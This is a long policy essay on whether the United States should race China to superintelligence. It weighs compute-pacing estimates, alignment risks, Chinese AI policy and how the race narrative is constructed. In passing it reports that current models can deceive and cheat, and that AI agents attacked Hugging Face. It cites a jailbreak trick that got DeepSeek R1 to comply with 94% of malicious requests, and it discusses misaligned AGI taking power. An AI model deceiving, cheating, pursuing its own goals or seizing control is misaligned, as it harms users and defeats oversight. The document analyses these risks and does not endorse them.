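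Dario Amodei of Anthropic has similar fears. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic adds that the first country to build a model is also the first to use it. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

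Amodei also expects China to be less careful. He wrote in September 2026, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic's paper reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

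These figures suggest that Chinese laboratories were doing less to prevent misuse. They provide little evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses criminals' requests can still pursue goals of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it competes with Chinese companies and wants the US government to tighten controls on the chips they need.

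*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of AI-enabled repression in China. Their permanent subjection would be a terrible outcome even if China never attacked anyone. But an American lead might do little to prevent it, because a government can watch its own citizens without the most advanced AI. Whether China would use superintelligence to dominate other countries is a separate question. Aschenbrenner points to its designs on Taiwan, but admits that he does not know its leaders' intentions.

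### A lead as time to be careful

Aschenbrenner thinks the leading country could use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Researchers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute from improving models to aligning them. A country two years ahead could do either and still finish first. With a lead of only two months, he expects it would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of being overtaken.

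He doubts that a treaty could provide that time. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. He argues that an agreement to hold back AI would be less stable, because a country that secretly broke it might need only a few months to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

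Aschenbrenner would therefore have the United States negotiate once it was clearly going to win the race. It would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits on who could build it. His model is the nuclear bargain in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

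A rival has the most reason to attack just when it realises it is about to lose. Aschenbrenner proposes the deal partly to prevent such a desperate act of sabotage, but the rival would have to trust a promise from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Any deal would therefore have to be mutual, and he thinks the United States should be prepared to use threats to encourage one.

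Anthropic makes a more modest version of the argument. It thinks that a close race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were well ahead. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. When it published this argument in May 2026, it estimated the lead at several months or more. A theft could erase even that and leave the laboratories with "no lead to burn on safety and alignment", as Harjas (2026) puts it in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*.

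Amodei applies similar reasoning to companies. He argues that if careful developers refuse to build powerful AI, they leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless. He calls Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier while taking precautions a "middle way". Staying at the frontier also gives researchers models worth studying. Amodei compares aligning the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models, by contrast, can deceive and cheat, so researchers can investigate why they do it. This is a good reason to want access to frontier models, though a country or company could have that access without being far ahead of everyone else.

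### Would faster progress reduce uncertainty?

In the Perry World House volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner would shorten the most dangerous period, the time before it arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She argues that uncertainty about each other's abilities and intentions similarly contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962.

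Kreps also expects AGI to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to forecast the economic effects of sanctions, the domestic consequences of a blockade, or the chance that a proxy war would spread. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might expect similar results and be less likely to misread each other. Kreps would welcome some uniformity in a military crisis, though critics complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

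Kreps's argument assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have progressed. They might learn this from published test results, hardware audits, or tracking of compute and electricity use. She acknowledges that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress is at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. She also accepts that AGI might make errors, which could cause escalation if leaders trusted the system too much.

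Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same volume. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. With progress that fast, he argues, developers cut corners and governments face more change than they can handle, so international crises become likely. The volume's editors think the disagreement is probably about the effects of competitive pressure, including whether it makes governments less willing to show each other what they have.

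If Brundage's forecast is closer to the truth, the uncertain period is nearly over anyway, and speeding up would mostly reduce the time for precautions. The uncertainty might also continue after AGI, because governments would then start wondering who was closest to superintelligence. Most of the stability Kreps hopes for comes from openness, which countries could have however fast they develop AI. But in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness about both sides' abilities makes a race more dangerous if a small lead is likely to decide it.

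### Can the United States afford to slow down?

If a lead is valuable because it buys time, a leader has to be able to slow down without losing it. In October 2026 Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated whether the United States could do this. Parrack takes it for granted that slowing down would make AI safer. By pacing he means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while people go on using AI as before. He argues in five steps:

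1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
2. One leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart.
3. Extra compute pays for more AI researchers and more simultaneous experiments. Because research is hard to divide into parallel tasks, a 3.5-fold advantage makes it only about 1.9 times as fast, if both laboratories' models are equally capable.
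4. The American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.
5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

The third step implies that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The table applies that relationship to other amounts of compute.

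| American research compute (Chinese laboratory = 1) | American research speed (Chinese laboratory = 1) | Share of American laboratory's compute left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | None |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 86% |

(The table assumes that the Chinese laboratory uses all its compute for research.)

One option Parrack suggests is for the American laboratory to use twice as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory. Its lead would then grow by about five months every year, measured in months of progress at the Chinese pace, and it would still have 43% of its compute for other work. With half as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would lose about three and a half months of its lead a year, so a six-month lead would last about 20 months. In this calculation, a laboratory can slow down a great deal before it falls behind.

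Parrack also works out how much compute each country would have left for AI workers after research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes a single American research effort. If three American laboratories each used half a unit, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

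Other estimates of the starting ratio are broadly similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, or about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at tenfold and growing. If the ratio were 6.4 and the gap between individual laboratories shrank in proportion, the American laboratory's research would be about 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9, so the conclusion would still hold, but by a smaller margin.

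The square-root relationship is less certain than the ratio. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, because compute then runs the researchers as well as their experiments. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that a Chinese laboratory finds or steals a much better method.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the Chinese laboratory in his comparison has less than about 29% of China's compute, a project using all of the country's compute would have more than the leading American laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this concentration matters more than national totals, and that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But it projects that a single frontier model will need millions of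 chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Pooling would also take compute from every other Chinese company, leaving little for the factories and armed forces that were supposed to benefit.

Another objection is that export controls might fail during a slowdown, letting China close the gap in compute. China's chipmakers lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that they will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, when it forecasts the crucial part of an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is improving, but that China's leading developers have never relied mainly on it. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

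These forecasts support a slowdown of a year or two better than one of ten, because every extra year gives China's chipmakers more time to catch up. The export controls could also fail sooner if Washington loosens them, as it did in July 2025 when it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China.

Parrack's last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. People usually judge this risk by how many months Chinese models are behind. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own compute, data and researchers, and some comes from smuggled chips, spying and copying American models. The progress that comes from copying would slow down if American progress did. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead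 and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage of a US slowdown, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and steal.

Nobody seems to know how much of China's progress is copied. If most of it is, America's lead would shrink slowly during a slowdown. If not, China could catch up before American officials noticed, because they would be estimating the lead from public models, and China's best models might be secret.

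A compute advantage also does little to help the United States supply the models that everyone else builds on. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win this way. China already leads in models that anyone can download, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks that inspections and tests before release would keep American companies from competing. His argument is about influence and markets, and someone who fears superintelligence might gladly give up some of both for a safer model.

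### What alignment would leave unsolved

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, question what all this extra time is supposed to achieve. People who want to race usually hope to make AGI safe by solving alignment. The paper lists five ways that AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- misaligned AGI takes power from people
- a person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world
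- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of AI-driven shocks wears society down until it collapses
- people hand over more and more decisions to AI, because anyone who refuses falls behind, until nobody can take control back

Alignment alone removes only the first risk. It could even make the second more likely, because an obedient machine is more useful to a tyrant.

How much this matters depends on the size of each risk. Suppose the five are independent and each has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. But if misalignment had a 20% chance and each of the others 1%, the total would again be about 23%, and solving alignment would reduce it to about 4%. Many supporters of a lead probably assume something like the second case.

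Supporters also argue that fast progress helps alignment, because researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this does little for the other four dangers. A better model can't by itself produce a treaty, and good laws need time for public debate, which the secrecy of a race would hinder. Even for alignment, doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to work with each generation of models.

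In a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, safety research raises the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level the developer has reached. Tests show when capability is about to pass the safe level, but they help only if the developer can then stop. A race makes stopping harder, so it makes much safety research less useful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma to show how these arguments change a country's choice. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. With these changes, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

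With these numbers, though, a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. If it had any doubt that its rival would hold back, it would race. The case for restraint therefore needs more support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that cooperation has benefits of its own and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that position.

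Like Rendall and colleagues, they fear that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Bauschard makes the same objection to the large lead that Amodei wants. He writes that Americans might see it as a cushion, but China could see it as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

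*Against racing to AGI* is a weaker argument against having a lead than against racing for one. It defines racing as basing one's decisions about AI on the goal of reaching AGI first. A country that already had nine times its rival's compute, and used much of it for safety, would not be racing in that sense. It might still provoke its rival, especially if it kept its lead by cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

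### Would the leader spend its lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if its holder gives up some of it to work on safety, and the record is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-4 at length when it was comfortably ahead, roughly as supporters of a lead would predict. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but *Against racing to AGI* notes reports that it did not keep this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

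Governments rarely know exactly how far ahead they are, as the missile race of the 1950s showed. A president unsure of the size of a lead will probably hesitate to give any of it up. Even a country that is sure of winning may keep taking risks, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and still rejected a slowdown.

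A company can more easily commit to giving up a lead for safety before it has one. Anthropic has promised to delay development if it is leading and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Such a promise is more credible if outsiders can check who is leading and how large the risk is. Otherwise, a company can always decide that its rivals are too close for it to delay.

The leader might also need more time than its lead provides. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of AI companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. If they are right, a lead of several months would be far too short without the compute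 advantage to extend it.

### Power at home

Aschenbrenner's argument about dictators applies to any country with robot soldiers. If a Chinese leader could use them to make rebellion impossible, so could an American president. A decisive American lead would also leave no foreign power strong enough to oppose that president. Katzke and Futerman count this danger among the reasons not to race, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

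Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he warns that it could allow "a surprise seizure of power", because it might give someone enormous power before courts or legislators could react. He fears an army of drones that obeyed illegal orders, and surveillance software that could work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. The laws protecting civil liberties did not anticipate such surveillance. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

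In an earlier essay, Anthropic's CEO called for democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, which he admitted was awkward to say as the head of one. These companies control huge data centres, understand the models better than anyone else, and have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

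These safeguards would be hard to add during a race. Legislators could use some of the time a lead provides to pass them, but the president and company executives whose power the safeguards would limit would also have to agree. A lead also tends to concentrate power, because keeping it requires secrecy and tight control over who can use the best models. This weakens the claim that it matters who wins, since a democracy might be the safer winner only if it remained a democracy afterwards.

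### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Laboratories could compare teams with different amounts of compute to measure how much it speeds up research. Evidence could also show how much of China's progress is copied, though Chinese companies have little reason to help provide it. Whether an American lead would provoke China, and whether a president would ever use that lead to make AI safer, are also factual questions, but the decisive evidence might arrive too late to use.

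People who accepted the same forecasts could still disagree about whether to race. Suppose that racing lowered the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of human extinction by five. Someone weighing these risks would race only if they thought Chinese domination was more than a quarter as bad as extinction. No experiment can show how bad one is compared with the other, although the judgement depends partly on facts, such as how long Chinese domination would last.

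The case for racing also depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right, which would require the nation's victory to be much better for the world. An American official might accept a slightly higher risk to everyone in return for a much safer United States, but a citizen of Brazil or Kenya would share the added risk of extinction and might gain nothing.

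People also differ over how much harm delay would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. For someone who is ill now, a year's delay could be fatal. A person who gives great weight to future generations would accept many years of delay to reduce the risk of extinction, even if they agreed with Amodei about medicine.

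## Are the United States and China really racing to superintelligence?

Several American companies openly want to build superintelligence, and a few Chinese ones have similar ambitions. But the Chinese government mostly wants AI used in factories, hospitals and offices, and the Trump administration mostly wants the world to buy American AI. The two governments compete hard, but a race to superintelligence would mean that each was speeding up for fear that the other would build it first. The evidence that Beijing has this fear is thin, and the evidence that Washington does is mixed.

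The case for American restraint depends partly on whether China is already racing.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's State Council set out its current aims in the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit the government to a particular method.

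China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which had a finish line.

Translation adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for its development in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025, stages a debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The Believer reads the Politburo's statement as a turn towards AGI. The Skeptic points out that an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, later explained the term as the opposite of specialised AI. The industry ministry then listed it for funding beside humanoid robots and the metaverse, for projects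 that planned data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

At a Politburo session devoted to AI, Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" that will lead a new industrial transformation but did not mention AGI, according to the High Capacity newsletter, reposted on the site Personal Learnings.

Some influential people in China sound as if they are racing. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of science policy, had recently said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and the Skeptic replies that China's regulations are consistent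 with Ding's statement. In 2023 Baidu, a large internet company, had to wait months for a licence to offer its chatbot to the public. The delay shows caution about releasing AI, though a company can continue its research while it waits for a licence.

Several levels of government in China also support embodied AI, a route to AGI that Americans may overlook. Embodied AI learns by acting in the physical world, usually through robots. *Embodied Intelligence*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, draws on reports about the Chinese work from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. So does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. China's work on embodied AI is far from a crash programme, but an analyst who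 looked only for huge clusters training language models would miss it.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, mainly because it found no centralised AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It warned that the situation could change, and that the signs would be a drastic centralisation of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The tone has changed somewhat. In September 2026 China's minister of state security called AI the main battleground of technological competition. But he did not name superintelligence as the goal, and the plans published since the debate still emphasise applications.

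### Large ambitions and smaller budgets

Chinese founders talk much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, described research on superintelligence and on aligning it, and wanted his company to lead the world. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, argued that AGI would create the largest industry of all, since wages make up about half of the world's output. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed with the optimists, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

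These ambitions had much less money behind them than American ones. The table sets out comparisons that ChinaTalk made in early 2025.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A large investment programme | Bank of China: $28 billion a year | Stargate: $100 billion a year (intended) |
| One company's spending | Alibaba: $17.5 billion a year, planned over three years | Amazon: $77.8 billion in 2024 |
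| Value of a leading start-up | $3.3 billion at most, leaving out DeepSeek | OpenAI: $300 billion |

(Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well as data centres.)

The Bank of China also spread its money across robotics, new materials and manufacturing, while Stargate, an American data-centre project, focused on compute for the most advanced AI. Chinese start-ups have raised more since then. But Transformer puts Zhipu's total, including its stock-market listing, at only about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

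The Believer can reasonably reply that China would build giant clusters if American export controls let it buy the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across small data centres that were often partly idle. If the Skeptic is right, a lack of conviction held China back more than a shortage of chips did.

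Both could be partly right. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. But Chinese leaders might aim higher if they had more chips.

### American aims and American chip sales

American officials regularly talk about the race. In June 2026 the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Its host, Ryan Hass, said the administration often cites the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies.

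Some of the Trump administration's actions do not fit well with a race to superintelligence. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved customers in China its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the H20 he had allowed that summer. Rendall and colleagues conclude from this repeated loosening of export controls that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. They also note that cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 targeted recently hired staff and so removed most of the government's AI employees. A government rushing to build superintelligence would more likely have hired such people.

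The chip sales make more sense if winning means market share. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. On that view, every H200 in a Chinese data centre helps America because Huawei loses a sale. Washington keeps China as a customer by selling it chips while still barring it from buying the machines that print the most advanced ones. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes that ban as Washington's most potent tool.

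Many national security experts reject this reasoning. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how the H20 decision angered them in the same summer as the White House's plan for winning the race. If superintelligence is only a few years away, the United States may be selling its rival the means to build it.

The Biden administration talked less about winning and took AGI more seriously. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared, several senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first could keep a lasting advantage. They responded mainly by trying to slow China down. The US government therefore acted most like it was racing to superintelligence before it adopted "winning the race" as a slogan.

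The idea of a race to superintelligence fits American companies better than it fits either government. The companies want superintelligence, spend enormous sums on it, and watch each other closely. But when one San Francisco laboratory speeds up because of another, the race is commercial, even if the laboratory's lobbyists talk about China.

### How far behind is China?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Among models that anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without making it available for download, and claims that it rivals the best American models.

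The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead over Chinese companies may be larger than it appears, unless those companies are holding models back too.

The gap in hardware is far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest. This gap of about 14 to one is wider than America's roughly nine-to-one advantage in total compute, which suggests that China's chips are still more scattered than America's. China has plenty of electricity but not enough chips, and Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

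Huawei's chips are still useful. DeepSeek said in December that they already handle a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Moving the work of answering customers' questions to new hardware is easier than moving the training of a frontier model, but it frees other chips for training.

John Rapley expects the gap to affect how the two governments see the danger of runaway AI. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026), he writes that AI capable of improving itself without human direction does not seem imminent in China, so Beijing sees the danger as a problem for the Americans to fix. He compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon, and he doubts that American worries will persuade Beijing to slow down.

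### China's draft export controls

Export restrictions can show what a government considers too valuable to share. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

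The draft moves China a little closer to the secrecy of a nuclear race. Rendall and colleagues had argued the same month that AI lacked such secrecy and technology controls. But the draft also offers simplified licences for open-source models, which no government did for nuclear weapons. A government that expected one model to decide the world's future would be unlikely to let companies give it away.

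Xi had committed China to open source in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a speech that ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called his most substantive on AI yet. He may have had competitive reasons, since free Chinese models take customers from American companies that charge for theirs. The commitment could also weaken. ChinaTalk's writers wondered whether Beijing could catch a Chinese model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos before its developer released it to everyone, and full nationalisation was one of the three futures they considered. Final rules that kept the best models inside China would be much better evidence of a race than the October draft.

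### Who tells the story of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). His claim is only about the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. He could be right about that even though China plainly wants to lead in AI.

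With Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, he then studied how technology companies have used the story. Liu draws on their paper in Transformer, and most of her evidence concerns lobbying:

- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
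- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".
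- In its comments on the White House's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. But the race could be real even if companies benefit from it. Companies with opposing interests also use the same argument: Anthropic and Nvidia both invoke competition with China, Anthropic to argue for restricting chip sales and Nvidia to argue for expanding them. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed RAND and CSET, two of the institutions that Liu credits with shaping Biden's policy.

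Companies did not invent the wider idea of competition over AI. Researchers at CSET searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI, including killer robots and a world without work, and found that competition was the most common. Politicians of both parties have since adopted it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell saying at the same Senate hearing that they wanted to beat China. The industry seems to have tied superintelligence, and its own requests, to a contest that politicians in Washington already believed in.

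### DeepSeek on Reddit and Zhihu

Chinese state media also tell a story about a race. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied how people discussed DeepSeek in the months after it released R1 in January 2025. They compared US government texts with articles from Xinhua, and posts on Reddit with posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They looked at three themes: national control of technology, the scale of computing, and openness.

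The four groups drew different lessons from the Nvidia chips on which DeepSeek had trained its model:

| | Official texts | Online posts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls are leaking | What R1 means for Nvidia's share price |
| China | The American blockade has failed | China still depends on Nvidia's software |

Both governments used R1 to confirm what they already thought. Export controls had led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, and DeepSeek got good results with it. A congressional committee treated this as a reason to look for further leaks, while Xinhua treated it as proof that controls only push Chinese firms to innovate. R1 also needed far less compute than people expected, but both governments remained enthusiastic about building on a large scale. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made new data centres and power supplies more urgent.

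Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which governments use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. They conclude that commentators do not merely describe an existing race. Their comparison of texts shows that officials told opposite stories about the same event, but it can't show what either government is building.

The study also qualifies Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim. Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China ahead of the United States, so Americans were not the only ones tracking who was in the lead. But Xinhua described the prize as technological independence, a much more modest goal than ruling the world with a superintelligence.

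### Does talk of a race persuade people?

Few Americans share their government's view that the United States is ahead in AI. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". In a survey of 3,488 adults that same month for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought that China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

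How much Americans say they care about leading in AI depends partly on how they are asked. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated its importance at six or more out of ten. Pew Research Center found that 43% considered it extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying so. When voters had to choose in Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Voters therefore put less pressure on Washington to race than politicians sometimes suggest.

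GovAI's 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment that tested whether talk of a race changes Americans' opinions. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity. A control group read none of these. Musk's warning reduced support for more spending on military AI by 27%, while the other two messages had little effect.

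Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an extra argument on people who already had a race in mind, and it doesn't show that talk of a race is harmless. Its respondents had also never used ChatGPT.

### Rivals misjudged

Americans have raced before against rivals who were not actually ahead. The Manhattan Project began because refugee physicists feared a German atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since scientists in Berlin had discovered how to split uranium in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a supply of uranium. But in 1942 the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and settled for modest research on reactors. The Americans learned this only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission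 found German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

By that time the project had helped create a real competitor. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on uranium fission. He guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Spies later confirmed his guess.

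The "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that Americans feared in the late 1950s, was just as imaginary. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where the companies that know most about the technology also gain from alarm about China. Even after US officials knew there was no missile gap, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

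Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. After signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and Western governments learned its true scale from defectors years later. Someone who relied on official Soviet texts would have been completely wrong about the programme.

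### What would a secret race look like?

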